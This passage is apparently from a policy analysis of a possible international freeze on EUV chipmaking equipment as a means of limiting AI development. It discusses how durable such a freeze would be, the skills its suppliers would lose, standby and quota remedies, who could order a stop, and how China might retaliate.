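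Counting three separate holdouts is already generous, because ASML could eventually build light sources without Cymer's factory in San Diego.

The three governments sometimes disagree. In the dispute over the MATCH Act, the Netherlands and the EU want to keep selling chipmaking equipment, and Washington wants them to stop. If the US gave up on a freeze and wanted more AI chips, Germany or the Netherlands would instead have to keep refusing to supply their most powerful ally. No dispute over chipmaking equipment has yet tested whether either would.

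The US would have many ways to press them. Trumpf, for example, sold about €760 million of goods in the US in the year to June 2026 (TRUMPF, 2026). The US was its largest market, and those sales exceeded Trumpf's EUV sales from the year before, so American tariffs could hurt it badly. Germany and the Netherlands also rely on the US for their defence.

Suppose, then, that the US has a 0.3 chance of dropping the freeze, and that Germany and the Netherlands would each have a 0.8 chance of following. The chance that all three drop it is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.19. The 0.8 is a guess, but a result near 0.2 seems more realistic than 0.027. The difference grows with time. If these are risks per four-year term of government, 0.2 gives about an even chance of collapse within 12 years, while 0.027 gives about 8%.

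### Would a freeze undermine itself?

Idle suppliers would lose skilled staff while countries outside the freeze kept building. Trumpf's recent history suggests how quickly a company cuts jobs when orders fall. It had 19,018 employees in June 2024 and 16,960 two years later, according to bbr.news' *Trumpf Is Growing Again Thanks to the U.S. Market*. INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN's *Trumpf* reported in November 2026 that the company was cutting 1,000 jobs even though profit had recovered to €480 million. These figures cover the whole group, and the EUV business may have lost few people or none. But Trumpf's owners are unusually patient. They backed the EUV laser even though they gave it a 5% chance of commercial success. If even they cut staff in a downturn, they are unlikely to keep hundreds of laser specialists idle for ten years at their own expense.

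The AI boom is also driving Trumpf's recovery, according to *Trumpf ist wieder zurück in der Gewinnspur und verachtfacht seinen Betriebsgewinn* (Mikisch, 2026). A freeze would therefore take work away from a growing part of its business.

China could keep developing its own EUV scanner during a freeze. Most outside forecasts put a competitive one no earlier than 2036, so a freeze that began in 2027 might give Chinese engineers about ten years to catch up while ASML made no progress. As they got closer, the US and its allies would have more reason to end the freeze.

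Governments may disagree about whether the lost skills are a drawback. Scher and colleagues note that if countries dismantled the chip supply chain, rebuilding the infrastructure for AI might take a decade or more. That delay would give other countries time to intervene if one broke the agreement. A government that mainly fears a violation might therefore welcome the loss of skills at Zeiss, while one that mainly fears being overtaken by China would want Zeiss ready to restart.

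Governments that wanted to preserve the skills could pay the suppliers to stay on standby, much as Germany has done with power stations. From 2016 it moved eight lignite units into a paid reserve, and in October 2022, during the gas crisis, it brought five back into service. Mirror polishing would be harder to keep in reserve, because polishers would lose their skill without practice. Zeiss might have to keep making practice mirrors and destroy them in front of inspectors.

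Servicing existing scanners would preserve some skills better than others. The scanners would still need droplet generators from Cymer and collectors from Zeiss, so the people who make those would stay in practice. But a scanner's projection mirrors don't need regular replacement, so the polishers with the rarest skill would have little to do. Trumpf's laser builders wouldn't get much practice either, because ASML's staff do nearly all the laser servicing.

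A small quota would solve this more directly. Five new scanners a year would add only 1.4% to an installed base of 360, and some would replace retired machines. The draft treaty takes the same approach to chips, with a cap that allows for replacements and modest growth. The risk is that chipmakers would bargain for a larger quota every year.

The other remedy is to limit rival programmes too. The draft treaty would bar members from setting up unmonitored chip supply chains, so if China joined, inspectors would have grounds to visit the EUV laboratory in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking the people who know how to build AI systems or make advanced chips, and estimate that there are hundreds to thousands of them.

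China would be accepting a permanent disadvantage, because other countries have about 360 EUV scanners and it has none. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for such limits, but Japan, which had to keep its battleship fleet to three-fifths the size of the British or American one, renounced the treaty in 1934. The draft treaty does offer China something in return, because members could normally buy AI chips from one another.

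These remedies can work against each other. A standby programme that reassures Washington could look to Beijing like preparation for a restart. China would then have more reason to keep its own programme going in secret.

### Who could order a stop?

Germany could try to block Zeiss and Trumpf from supplying ASML on security grounds. US export rules cover only some of the parts. Neither company has an obvious reason to stop deliveries voluntarily, since it would lose income and could face claims from ASML.

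A German order could be lawful and still seem illegitimate abroad. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would lose access to machines their chip industries depend on because of a decision they had no vote in. ASML would probably challenge the order in court, and the Dutch government or the European Commission might join the case. Ansari lists sovereignty among the main threats to controls on computing power, and here it would be a problem for both Germany and the countries losing access.

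Barnett and colleagues think a single government could impose a moratorium on new chips as a last resort, and that the mere possibility might push rivals to cooperate. Germany could try the same with Zeiss's mirrors, but it would have to accept its allies' anger for as long as the talks lasted.

The draft treaty would have more international backing, but its council would start with only the US and China, leaving out the Netherlands and Germany, whose companies would have to stop work. The council could later add countries with particular leverage over AI development, and both would have a strong claim. Giving them seats early might make them more willing to keep the freeze going later, but every council decision needs consensus, so each new member would gain a veto.

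### What China could withhold

China would have little reason to retaliate against a freeze that covered only new EUV scanners, because it can't buy them anyway and its competitors would no longer be able to either. It would have much more reason if the freeze also covered DUV scanners, servicing or its own EUV programme.

Trumpf's sales in China were about €450 million in the year to June 2026, according to bbr.news, or about a tenth of the group's total. Beijing could shut the company out of that market fairly easily, because most of what Trumpf sells there is ordinary industrial equipment that other companies also sell. Refusing to buy from ASML would hurt China more, since its chip factories still need DUV scanners.

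China could do more damage by withholding materials. It dominates the production of gallium and of the rare-earth magnets used in electric motors, including those in chipmaking equipment. Stockpiles would protect ASML and its suppliers for a while, but car and machinery makers use far more magnets and would feel a shortage sooner.

Such pressure can work quickly. In September 2025, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China responded by stopping exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes there. The chips are cheap and simple, but carmakers across Europe warned that they would soon have to halt production without them. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, about seven weeks after issuing it. German carmakers were among those short of chips, so the export stop also put pressure on the German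 government.
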